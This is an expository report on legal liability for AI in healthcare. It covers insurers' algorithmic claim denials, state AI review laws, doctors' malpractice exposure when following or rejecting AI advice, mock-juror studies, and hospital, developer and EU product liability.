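No court had decided by late 2026 whether nH Predict replaced the doctors. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) reports that neither side had questioned a witness about the facts under oath by 10 August. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for permission to represent other patients, and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. These dates may have slipped, because in September the same judge postponed the plaintiffs' expert evidence by a month and invited proposals for other new deadlines.

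### What the doctor has to consider

California responded to cases like these with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025. It covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". The tool may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional must make that decision, after reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. California's older rule specified who had to decide, and SB 1120 added the requirement to review this information.

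SB 1120 also requires the software to use information about the individual patient and prohibits it from basing its output solely on data about a group. State officials can inspect the software.

Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, is close to California's, but other states have chosen different wording. Since July 2026, Arizona has required medical directors to review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars an automated system from making a refusal "wholly or partly". Nebraska prohibits only refusals based solely on AI, which makes it easier for an insurer to argue that a doctor's quick signature is enough.

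Medicare law displaces these state laws for Medicare Advantage patients, as *Lokken* shows. Federal law also generally prevents the state laws from applying to *self-funded* plans, in which an employer pays its workers' medical claims itself and may hire a company such as Cigna only to administer them. Most Americans with insurance through work are in such plans. Federal rules require these plans to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a medical judgment, but not before the first refusal.

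Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes, along with Medicare's coverage criteria. A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review a refusal before the insurer issues it. Guidance from February 2024 allows insurers to use software to help predict how long a patient will need care, but they may not end care based on the prediction alone.

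The government's own Medicare programme has traditionally required little prior authorisation. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR has tested it for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review the requests, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one. Providers can skip the request, but Medicare then reviews the claim before paying it.

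The companies in WISeR receive a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. If the share were 15%, refusing a $20,000 implant would earn the company $3,000. The quality adjustment and the provider's right to resubmit a request reduce the incentive to refuse too much. But the clinician who is supposed to check the software works for a company that earns more when it refuses care, so the clinician's signature deserves at least as much scrutiny as the signatures of Cigna's doctors.

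### The ten-second doctor

Suppose a program recommends refusing 1,000 requests for nursing care, each with a 30-page file. A physician opens each file for ten seconds and always agrees, finishing in under three hours. The California ruling does not settle her case, because she opens the files, which Cigna's doctors did not, and spends eight times as long on each case as they did.

| Rule | Does she break it? | The insurer's best reply |
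|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 | Almost certainly, because she cannot have considered the history and circumstances | The law sets no minimum time |
| Arizona | Almost certainly, because she relied on the program | She judged independently and happened to agree |
| Texas | Probably, because the program made at least part of the decision | The program only made a recommendation |
| Nebraska | Unclear | Her look at the file was a second basis for the refusal |
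| Medicare Advantage | Probably, if the program relied on similar patients | The program had considered the patient's own records |
| WISeR | Probably, because the clinician's decision is a formality | A licensed clinician signed |
| Self-funded employer plan | Probably, if the plan promises a doctor's decision | The plan made no such promise |

The Medicare Advantage rule would be harder to apply if the program were a language model that had read all 30 pages. The refusal might be based on the patient's history, the doctor's recommendation and the notes, even though the physician had read almost none of them. The insurer would still have to show that her glance counted as a review. SB 1120 is clearer because it requires a human to consider that information, however thorough the software was. Without that requirement, the insurer could choose both the program and the standard for judging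 its work, though the requirement may look wasteful if the program reads files better than a tired doctor does.

These rules mostly bind the insurer, but the physician may still have to answer to a licensing board. In 1997 an Arizona appeals court let the state medical board investigate an insurer's medical director who had refused to approve gallbladder surgery. The court considered his refusal a medical decision, even though he had never treated the patient.

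### How a regulator could prove it

A regulator could start with the software's logs, which may record when the physician opened each file, which pages she viewed and when she signed. Cigna gave its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had handled, and the regulator could divide the hours they worked by those totals to estimate the average time per case. But an insurer that expects regulators to check review times can tell its doctors to leave each file open for five minutes.

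Her record of agreement is harder to fake but, like a loan officer's, it proves little by itself. The regulator could have independent doctors re-examine 200 of the refusals at random. Suppose they find 20 wrong, which suggests about 100 errors in the full 1,000. A physician who caught only one error in ten would have disagreed about ten times, and the chance of her never disagreeing would be about one in 38,000. If the independent doctors find no errors, the regulator can still use the logs to show that the physician who signed did not read the files, but it has much weaker evidence that patients suffered.

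Evidence about pay and pressure could show why a doctor always agreed with the algorithm. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it evaluated and paid the doctors and care coordinators who made recommendations about post-acute care. UnitedHealth also had to provide documents about its internal AI review board and about whether it had designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions. The court sensibly did not order it to disclose the source code, which could show how the tool made its predictions but not whether anyone was free to ignore them.

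The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but UnitedHealth could have changed its policies or staff at the same time. To separate any effect of the tool from such changes, the court let the plaintiffs see records from 2017 onwards, more than two years before UnitedHealth began using it.

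A regulator with inspection powers can ask for such records at once. Lokken's estate waited more than two years after filing its lawsuit to get this order. The three Cigna patients lost their claims about PxDx because they could not show that the system had handled their bills. Maryland requires insurers to report whether they used AI in their refusals, so its regulator does not have to wait for a patient to find out.

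## Who is liable when a doctor follows or rejects an AI recommendation?

An insurer's medical director judges a file, usually without meeting the patient. A treating doctor has to decide whether to follow an AI recommendation while caring for the patient, who can sue over that choice if it goes wrong. As of early December 2026, there seemed to be no reported judgment on whether a doctor was negligent in following or rejecting a modern AI system's advice. The best guides to how a court would rule are older negligence rules, a few cases about ordinary software, and experiments with mock jurors.

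### One drug, two doses

Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen examined when a doctor might be liable for following or rejecting an AI recommendation in *JAMA* in 2019. In their example, as described by Dai and Singh (2021), a patient with ovarian cancer needs the drug bevacizumab. The standard dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every three weeks. An AI system may recommend that dose, or it may recommend five times as much, 75 milligrams per kilogram, because something in the patient's record suggests she needs more.

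For simplicity, suppose that only one of the two doses is right for each patient, and that the wrong one injures her by poisoning her or letting the cancer grow. The program can recommend either dose, its recommendation can be right or wrong, and the doctor can follow or reject it, which makes eight possible outcomes.

| The program recommends | The doctor | Injury? | Negligence under existing American law? |
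|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mg/kg, correctly | Follows and gives 15 | No | No. This is standard care, and it worked |
| 15 mg/kg, correctly | Rejects and gives 75 | Yes | Yes. The doctor left standard care and harmed the patient |
| 15 mg/kg, wrongly | Follows and gives 15 | Yes | No. This is what a competent doctor would have given |
| 15 mg/kg, wrongly | Rejects and gives 75 | No | No claim. The doctor took a risk, but there is no injury to compensate |
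| 75 mg/kg, correctly | Follows and gives 75 | No | No claim, for the same reason |
| 75 mg/kg, correctly | Rejects and gives 15 | Yes | No. The doctor gave standard care, although the program knew better |
| 75 mg/kg, wrongly | Follows and gives 75 | Yes | Yes. The program's advice does not excuse leaving standard care |
| 75 mg/kg, wrongly | Rejects and gives 15 | No | No. This is standard care, and it worked |

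Four of the eight patients are harmed, and the two of them who received the higher dose have a good claim. The program had recommended that dose in one case and advised against it in the other, but the doctor is liable in both. A doctor who keeps to 15 milligrams is not liable in any of the four cases where that happens, regardless of what the program recommended or whether the patient was harmed.

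This can put a doctor's legal interest in conflict with the patient's interests. Suppose the program recommends the higher dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who always follows it injures 20 patients, all of whom may have a good claim, while a doctor who always rejects it injures 80, none of whom has one. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues concluded that the safest way to use medical AI, in terms of liability, is as a "confirmatory tool" that supports what the doctor would have done anyway. They recognized the drawback of this approach. A program that is better than doctors at choosing doses must sometimes recommend a different dose than they would, and the threat of a lawsuit encourages doctors to ignore those recommendations.

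The example is cruder than real practice. A fivefold dose would alarm any oncologist, whereas a program is more likely to recommend 10% or 20% more than usual, which may fall within the range that competent doctors already use. The table also depends on the doctor knowing which recommendation is standard. In the blood-thinner case, the program's dose was standard for a patient weighing 154 kilograms but more than double the standard dose for the actual patient. The doctor who approved it may have sincerely believed it was standard. Whether that was negligent depends on whether a competent doctor would have noticed that the weight was wrong.

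### When following the program becomes normal

The standard of care is whatever competent doctors do, or ought to do, so it can change as they start to rely on AI. Price and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec, predicted that relying on AI to depart from the usual standard would become a defence "well before" courts held doctors liable for rejecting its advice.

Many American states have a rule that protects a doctor from liability for doing what a respectable minority of the profession would do. Once a respectable minority of oncologists follow an AI dosing program, the rule protects any doctor who follows it. A doctor who ignores the program is still protected until hardly any competent oncologist would do the same.

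| How competent oncologists treat the program | Doctor wrongly gives 75 mg/kg on its advice | Doctor wrongly gives 15 mg/kg against its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Few of them rely on it | Liable | Not liable |
| A respectable minority rely on it | Probably not liable | Not liable |
| Nearly all of them rely on it | Not liable, unless something should have warned the doctor | Probably liable, unless the doctor had a good reason |

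In the middle row, the doctor is fairly safe from liability whether they follow or reject the recommendation, so they can do what seems best for the patient. This position is attractive and could last for decades, because doctors who trained without the program may keep practising without it.

A recent change in American legal doctrine might shorten it. The traditional test compares a doctor with what others in the specialty customarily do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges but do not bind them, restated the test as the care that the profession regards as *competent*. Mello points out in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides for health professionals, that customary practice can fall short of this standard. If good trials showed that the dosing program saved lives, a patient could argue that the oncologists who ignored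 it had all failed to provide competent care.

No tool seems to have reached the bottom row yet. The law professor David Simon said in Medical Economics' *Defining AI liability* (October 2025) that an AI system's output would not settle whether a doctor was negligent unless courts had accepted the system as the standard of care, which he considered a high bar. Courts will presumably have to accept tools one at a time, since a program that reads scans could become standard while one that sets chemotherapy doses remains experimental. A regulator's clearance or a specialist society's guideline would be good evidence that either program had become standard.

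Even then, a doctor could not follow the program blindly. If it recommended a drug known to cause birth defects to a pregnant woman with mild nausea, a competent doctor would refuse, however good the program's record. It is less clear how much checking a court would expect when the recommendation looks plausible and the doctor can't see how the program reached it.

### The English test

English law reaches a similar result by different reasoning, as *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains. The leading case is *Bolam* (1957). A patient received electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or physical restraint, and the convulsions injured him severely. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether those precautions were wise. The court held that a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts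 as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

On its own, that test would let a profession excuse bad habits. In *Bolitho* (1997), which concerned a child who died after nobody had intubated him, the House of Lords added that the body of opinion must have a logical basis. The defendant still won because the Lords thought the medical judgment reasonable, but courts have since used the requirement against doctors. In *Marriott v West Midlands* (1999), a doctor did not refer a patient with a head injury for tests. The court found this indefensible because the possible harm, though unlikely, was so grave.

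An English oncologist who gave 75 milligrams per kilogram on the program's advice would therefore need to find a responsible group of oncologists who would have done the same for logical reasons. The program's recommendation might not be a good enough reason. An oncologist who rejected the advice and gave the usual dose would easily find supporting experts, and would lose only if the court thought the experts' reasoning was illogical.

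Guidelines make this more predictable. Judges rely on guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments. A doctor who follows a NICE guideline has strong evidence of reasonable practice, and a doctor who departs from one needs to explain why. So if NICE recommended the dosing program for patients like this one, an oncologist who overruled it without recording a reason would face a much greater risk of liability than the table for American law suggests.

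Doctors in England also have to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and the alternatives to it. An oncologist who proposed five times the usual dose without mentioning that it was unusual could be negligent for that omission, even if the dose was defensible.

Some American scholars have argued that malpractice law will require doctors to use a machine once it is demonstrably better than they are at diagnosis. Berz disagrees. Negligence depends on what a human could reasonably understand and act on in the circumstances, and a machine's better average does not settle that. A machine with a better average can also do badly for some groups of patients. If a program is right for 95% of patients overall but only 70% of those with a rare blood disorder, a doctor who overrules it for one of those patients may be acting sensibly. Berz would recognise a duty to use or rely on AI only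 where an institution has endorsed the tool and doctors can get meaningful information about how it works and why it reached a particular output.

The first condition seems right, because an individual doctor cannot be expected to run clinical trials. The second is more doubtful. If an opaque program has done well in large trials on patients like the doctor's, also requiring an explanation would protect doctors who ignore the program, and some of their patients would be harmed as a result. A different problem with opacity is that a hospital might benefit from having kept no record of what the program recommended. Berz answers this well by pointing out that English courts can draw an inference against a party that failed to keep or disclose evidence under its control.

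### What courts have decided

American courts have decided more cases about software in general. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. The medical cases fell into three groups. One concerned software that manages care, such as a drug-ordering screen that led doctors to believe they had scheduled a medicine when they had not. Another concerned software inside devices, including an infusion pump that delivered a lethal dose of morphine after a person reprogrammed it wrongly. These two groups mostly raise questions about hospitals and manufacturers.

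The relevant cases are the remaining ones, in which a doctor consults software and then decides. The best example is *Sampson v. HeartWise*. According to the opinion on FindLaw, two family doctors who ran a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, had a licence to use a Texas company's heart-screening program. Joshua Sampson, a young man with a family history of congenital heart defects, went there for screening. The program classified him as "normal", the doctors followed it, and he died weeks later.

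The Supreme Court of Alabama decided *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* on 26 May 2023. Mello and Guha report that the case could go to trial on the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised the program's result or reached the right answer themselves. The negligence claim against the developer failed, partly because its licence agreement left the final decision to the doctors.

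*Sampson* fits the row of the table in which a program is wrong, its advice departs from standard care and the doctor follows it. The court did not treat the program's result as an excuse, as Price and colleagues would have predicted. But the court only allowed the case to go to trial and did not find negligence. It is also unclear how far the case would guide a court dealing with a neural network. Mello and Guha found that courts did not seem to distinguish AI from older software, so a judge might well apply *Sampson* directly. A doctor who had followed a neural network could fairly reply that the family history in *Sampson* was in the notes for anyone to read, whereas nobody can read a neural network's reasons.

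Patients also face practical obstacles. They have to show that the doctor was unreasonable to follow or reject the program's recommendation. Because programs work better for some groups than others, it is hard to prove that the doctor should have known the output was unreliable for a particular patient. Causation is also hard to prove, because if doctors with the program injure fewer patients than doctors without it, the hospital can argue that the patient might have been harmed anyway. Mello adds that few people injured by negligence ever make a claim, and that there is little evidence of claims about software so far.

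In one of her teaching cases, a hospital uses a program to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program checks 60 items in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when it estimates the risk at 25% or more. Nurses used to screen patients themselves at the start of each shift, with a less accurate calculator. Mr Park has just had surgery, and his normal readings are unusual, so the program misses his sepsis and does not alert the nurse. The nurse notices too late, and Mr Park dies.

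The program gave the nurse no recommendation to follow or reject, so the patient's family would have to argue that a competent nurse would have watched more closely even without one. That argument is hard to win if the hospital introduced the program so that nurses could stop doing the old checks, and it seems fairer to ask the hospital why it let them stop.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported on 23 November 2026 that experts still saw few established precedents on how AI changes malpractice in a field like radiology. No authoritative ruling addresses a doctor who overruled correct AI advice, or when relying on AI becomes part of the standard of care.

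### What mock jurors make of the two doses

American juries decide most malpractice cases that reach a verdict, so one way to predict a ruling is to ask potential jurors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) did this with the bevacizumab example in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* In March 2020 they recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and kept the 1,356 who passed comprehension checks.

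Each person read one of four versions of the story. A fully approved program that the hospital routinely used recommended either 900 or 4,500 milligrams. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

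Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table compares both sets of ratings with what Price and colleagues' reading of the law would predict.

| What the doctor did | Prediction from existing law | Mean rating, 2020 | Mean rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
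| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | Not liable | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Accepted advice to give the higher dose | Liable | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Rejected advice to give the higher dose | Not liable | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | Liable | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020 the doctor who gave five times the usual dose on the program's advice got a higher rating than the one who gave the usual dose against its advice. This suggests that jurors care about more than standard care, since otherwise the first and third rows would have the highest ratings.

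In 2020 a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 with the program's support and 4.55 without it. That support added 1.22 points for either dose. Giving the standard dose instead of the higher one added 0.68 points, whether or not the program agreed. Agreement with the program therefore raised the doctor's score nearly twice as much as standard care did.

In the 2023 survey, agreeing with the program raised ratings by 0.42 points and providing standard care raised them by 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their result as a replication, and the order of the four ratings is the same. But the effect of agreeing with the program was about two-thirds smaller than in the 2020 survey, and the difference between accepting and rejecting the higher dose was no longer significant. The question's wording differed slightly between the two surveys, which may explain some of the change. People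 may also have become less impressed by AI between 2020 and 2023.

German courts appoint independent experts whose opinion on the standard of care is often decisive, so Tacconelli and colleagues also questioned 248 doctors at four German university hospitals. These doctors were more lenient overall than the American public. They rated accepting the program's advice at about 6, whichever dose it recommended, compared with 5.31 for rejecting advice to give the standard dose and 5.79 for rejecting advice to give the higher one. Another 1,358 members of the German public favored standard care slightly more. If anything, then, the doctors gave the program's advice more weight than the laypeople did.

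### Missing what the AI found

A radiologist who misses a tumour on a scan is in a different position from an oncologist choosing a dose, because a missed tumour is not an acceptable alternative treatment. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how AI affects blame for such mistakes. More than 1,300 people took part, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

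Bettelheim reports on a study in which participants considered two stories about radiologists. In one, the radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Smaller shares did so when the AI had also missed it. Bernstein believes that missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

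Hindsight probably plays a part. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts that the radiologist Leonard Berlin observed, long before AI, that once jurors have been shown an abnormality and can see it themselves, it is hard to persuade them to forgive a trained specialist for missing it. The AI's mark on the scan shows them the abnormality and also proves that it could be detected at the time. An article in AJMC (2026) suggests that people may also have unrealistic expectations of what AI can do, which would make a doctor who contradicted it look worse.

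Fewer participants found against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 head scans, of which 20 show a bleed. It catches 18 of the bleeds and wrongly flags 49 (5%) of the 980 healthy scans. Of its 67 warnings, 49 are false, so a radiologist who dismisses one will be right about three times in four. Jurors who aren't given these figures see only that the doctor ignored a correct warning, and not that most of the warnings the doctor had to sort through were false.

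Defence lawyers therefore have good reason to obtain a system's error rates and show them to the jury. This evidence will help less as the systems improve. If only five warnings in 100 were false, it would make a doctor who dismissed a warning look reckless.

Radiologists can also protect themselves by reading a scan twice. A later study by researchers at Brown, Penn State and Seton Hall, published in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026, varied how the radiologist worked with the AI (Penn State, *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). In the scenario, a radiologist checking for a stroke missed a bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants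 blamed the radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice.

The second look did not help the patient, since the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Participants were rewarding the effort. That is reasonable, because negligence depends on how careful someone was, but the extra look takes time. If it takes two minutes per scan, a radiologist who reads 60 scans a day spends two more hours on them, and hospitals often buy these systems to save time.

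### Why it pays to agree

A radiologist may think an AI has flagged a scan by mistake. If she follows the warning and orders another scan, the worst likely result is a worried patient and an unnecessary bill, which rarely lead to a lawsuit. If she dismisses the warning and is wrong, roughly three in four potential jurors may side with the patient. Dismissing it correctly brings her no legal benefit, since no case reaches a jury.

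Sometimes this pressure leads to good medicine. If the patient has a one in ten chance of a brain bleed, the doctor should order the scan anyway. But the pressure is much the same when the chance is one in 10,000, because a jury would hear only about the patient whose bleed she missed. Bernstein worries about such "defensive medicine", in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves.

The opposite error is less visible. Suppose the AI finds nothing, but the doctor half-notices a faint shadow and lets it go. If it turns out to be a tumour, the experiments suggest that jurors will be more forgiving because the AI missed it too. A responsible person is needed because he or she will sometimes disagree with the AI, but the experiments suggest that in both situations the doctor is safer agreeing with it.

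Surgeons may have less time to resolve a disagreement with an AI recommendation than radiologists, who can return to a scan later. CLASSICA, an EU-funded project, is testing software that tells a surgeon during a bowel operation whether tissue looks cancerous, and its researchers have held focus groups on liability with surgeons from the EU and the United States. If the software flags tissue that looks healthy to the surgeon, the surgeon has to decide whether to cut while the patient is on the table. If the hospital stores the software's output, a lawyer can later examine the moment when the surgeon overruled it.

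When an AI program recommends a standard chemotherapy dose, both the traditional liability rules and jurors favour following it, so a doctor who overrules it would need to be very sure. When the program recommends an unusual dose, the traditional rules favour rejecting it, while jurors are indifferent or mildly favour accepting it. The doctor then has a fairly free choice, which is more favourable to useful AI than Price and colleagues expected in 2019.

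### How far to trust the experiments

Participants read a vignette, a short written story, whereas a trial may last for weeks. At a real trial, each side would call an expert to explain whether following the program was reasonable, and the jurors would deliberate before voting. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that their participants heard no experts. They also excluded 693 people, about a third of those who finished the survey, for failing comprehension checks. Real jurors who misunderstand the case stay on the jury, but the results held when the excluded people were put back in.

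Participants rated the doctors on a seven-point scale and did not give verdicts. In 2020, only the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose scored below the midpoint of 4, and in 2023 no doctor did. If the midpoint separates acceptable from unacceptable conduct, participants thought most of these doctors had behaved acceptably, and the program's advice only changed how sure they were. Bernstein's participants did choose a side, so the radiology figures are a better guide to who would win in court.

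The dose ratings all come from one scenario involving one drug. Participants knew that the hospital used the program routinely, and they might judge a doctor who had consulted a chatbot at home differently. Because the patient has already been injured in every scenario, the experiments can estimate how a jury would treat the doctor after an injury, but not how likely an injury is. A doctor who is confident that the program's advice would harm the patient should reject it, since preventing the injury is the surest way to avoid a malpractice suit.

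The results transfer poorly to England, where judges decide negligence cases without a jury, though judges can also be swayed by hindsight. Most American cases settle, but the lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind, so a radiologist's insurer that expects three in four jurors to side with the patient will offer more. The direction of the findings is more believable than their size, because agreeing with AI helped the doctor in studies of two different medical tasks, and the German doctors showed a tendency similar to the American public's.

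### A shield for doctors who agree

Doctors have noticed that they are exposed to liability. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, said in October 2026 that healthcare providers remain the liable party in most American states when something goes wrong with an AI tool (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). The public seems to accept this. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered doctors more liable than the companies that sold the AI, the health systems that adopted it or the regulators. The researchers attributed this to a belief that the human controls the technology, which is very close to Elish's account of the moral crumple zone.

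In November the American Medical Association called for state and federal laws to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the association is especially concerned about AI that employers require doctors to use, and about recommendations based on incomplete test results that a doctor cannot check. In such cases it wants the developer held responsible, and possibly the health system that required the tool.

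That is fair to a doctor who had no choice about the program and no way to see its mistake. But a law worded that way would protect the oncologist who followed a wrong recommendation much more clearly than the one who rejected a right one, since a doctor who overrules a program can hardly blame it for the injury. The law would give doctors another reason to agree with the program, and could remove a reason to check its work if "used as intended" meant only clicking "approve". Better protection would depend on what the doctor did before deciding. It would cover a doctor who looked at the weight, the test results and the scan and wrote down a sensible reason for either following or rejecting the recommendation. Mello already advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, along with what went into the program, what came out and which version produced it. A doctor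 who overrules a correct warning will need that note most, but is also the most likely to be in a hurry when writing it.

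## When does liability pass to the firm, the hospital or the developer?

The American Medical Association wants a liability shield that would move the cost of some AI errors from doctors to developers and health systems. Much of that cost already falls on others. Suppose the overdose of blood thinner causes a bleed in the patient's brain, and a court values the harm at €300,000. The hospital might have to pay if its staff were careless, or if it chose and ran the program badly. The developer might have to pay if the program was defective. Whoever pays the patient may be able to recover the money from someone else under a contract.

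### The hospital's staff and the hospital itself

Vicarious liability covers every employee, not only the doctor. If a nurse carelessly typed the weight in pounds, the hospital has to pay even if any reasonable doctor would have trusted the chart. English law in principle lets an employer reclaim the money from the careless employee, but NHS hospitals do not normally do this. Patients in the United States can rely less on vicarious liability because many hospital doctors are independent contractors, though courts may still hold the hospital liable if the patient reasonably believed that the doctor worked for it.

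A hospital can also be negligent even when none of its staff were. Suppose the ward's scales show pounds by default, the form on the screen asks for "weight" without specifying a unit, and each doctor has ten seconds to check each dose. The nurse and the doctor may both have acted competently under conditions the hospital created. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a hospital owes patients duties of its own, including duties to maintain safe equipment and adopt adequate rules for their care. A dosing program is equipment, and the hospital's rules govern how much time a doctor gets to check its output.

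The review *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* recommends separating a doctor's improper use of an AI tool from an error attributable only to the hospital that manages the tool. If a patient receives a wrong dose, for example, one test is whether another competent doctor would have stopped it. If nine in ten would have approved the dose, blaming the doctor on duty makes little sense.

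If the hospital's records show that pharmacists had already reported three doubled doses that year and nobody had changed the form, the hospital would struggle to defend the fourth. In England, the patient's lawyer could ask for the safety case that the clinical safety officer approved and check whether it mentioned weights in pounds. It is less clear what a court would expect of a small hospital with nobody who can test a model, but the court could at least expect it to ask for the developer's test results and compare the program's doses with its pharmacists' for a few weeks.

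### A doctor between the developer and the patient

Product defect, organisational failure and professional fault have different legal bases, as *Beyond Automation* points out, so a court that blames the hospital may also hold the developer liable. In the United States, a patient can claim that a product was badly designed, badly made or sold without an adequate warning. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* explains that a design claim requires a foreseeable risk and a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced it. The patient must also show that the product was not reasonably safe without that alternative. An alternative design for the dosing program would have queried any weight that was double the last one.

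A claim about warnings is harder to win because of the *learned intermediary doctrine*. Under this American rule, the manufacturer of a drug or medical device generally fulfils its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, because the doctor knows the patient and can judge how the warning applies. If the maker of a blood thinner warns doctors about the risk of bleeding and a doctor does not tell the patient, the patient may have a claim against the doctor but usually not against the maker.

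Etkin and Joralemon (2026) apply the doctrine to AI in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*. They think that when a program supports a doctor who makes the decision, the doctrine may protect the developer from claims that it failed to warn. The developer of the dosing program might therefore have done enough by telling doctors that the program does not check units. When a chatbot advises patients directly, no doctor receives the warning, so the developer loses this protection.

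*From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a critique from June 2026, argues that the doctrine is poorly suited to generative AI because it assumes that the doctor is well placed to evaluate the product's risks. A language model can invent convincing evidence for its advice, and a busy doctor is less able than the developer to detect this. The objection is strong for invented evidence but weaker for mistaken units, because a doctor who knows that the program does not check units knows what to look for. A general warning that "outputs may be inaccurate" does not help the doctor identify which doses to check, so a court could reasonably find it inadequate, which would leave the developer unprotected.

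In its classic form, the doctrine does not block claims about bad design. But a developer can argue that the doctor's decision was the real cause of the injury. A licence that leaves the final decision to the doctor can support this argument, as it did in *Sampson*.

Developers are more exposed to liability when no doctor stands between their software and the user. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court held in May 2025 that a chatbot can be a product in a design claim, despite the disclaimers in its terms of service. The case settled in January 2026, before any appeal court had considered the point.

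Etkin and Joralemon argue that courts may come to expect a careful doctor to ask patients whether a chatbot has advised them, even if the doctor has never used one. They cite a study in which ChatGPT reported no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and verapamil, a heart drug, although the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those, or about 7% of everyone surveyed, had changed their medication because of it. Asking takes a few seconds, so the expectation would be reasonable, but it would also make the doctor partly responsible for catching the chatbot developer's mistakes.

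English law has no settled equivalent of the doctrine. In *A v National Blood* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew about the risk, but *Products in a Pandemic* reports that the judge refused to attribute their knowledge to the patients. In the later case of *Wilkes v DePuy*, the court accepted that a medical product's instructions and warnings affect how safe it has to be, according to *Core Legal Challenges for Medical 3D Printing in the EU*.

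### Defective software in the EU

Developers in the EU will find it harder to leave liability with the doctor. The revised Product Liability Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original text, which had set the start one day later. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but an update that substantially modifies a program makes it a new product.

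A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The court has to allow for foreseeable mistakes by users, including lapses of concentration, and these surely include entering a weight in pounds instead of kilograms. But some patients do weigh 154 kilograms, so accepting that number does not by itself make the program defective. The patient has a better case if the hospital's records showed 70 kilograms a month earlier and the program ignored them.

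The developer could not defend an otherwise defective program by pointing to a warning about units, and the doctor's failure to notice the weight would not reduce what the developer owed the patient. These two rules remove most of the protection that an American developer gets from having a doctor between it and the patient.

The developer is unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that a recommended dose is only information, which the directive does not count as a product. The directive names AI systems as products and recognises that software can cause damage when it runs. The argument would probably protect the publisher of an e-book with a wrong dosing table. In 2021 the CJEU relied on a similar distinction when it held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, even though its advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes had injured a reader.

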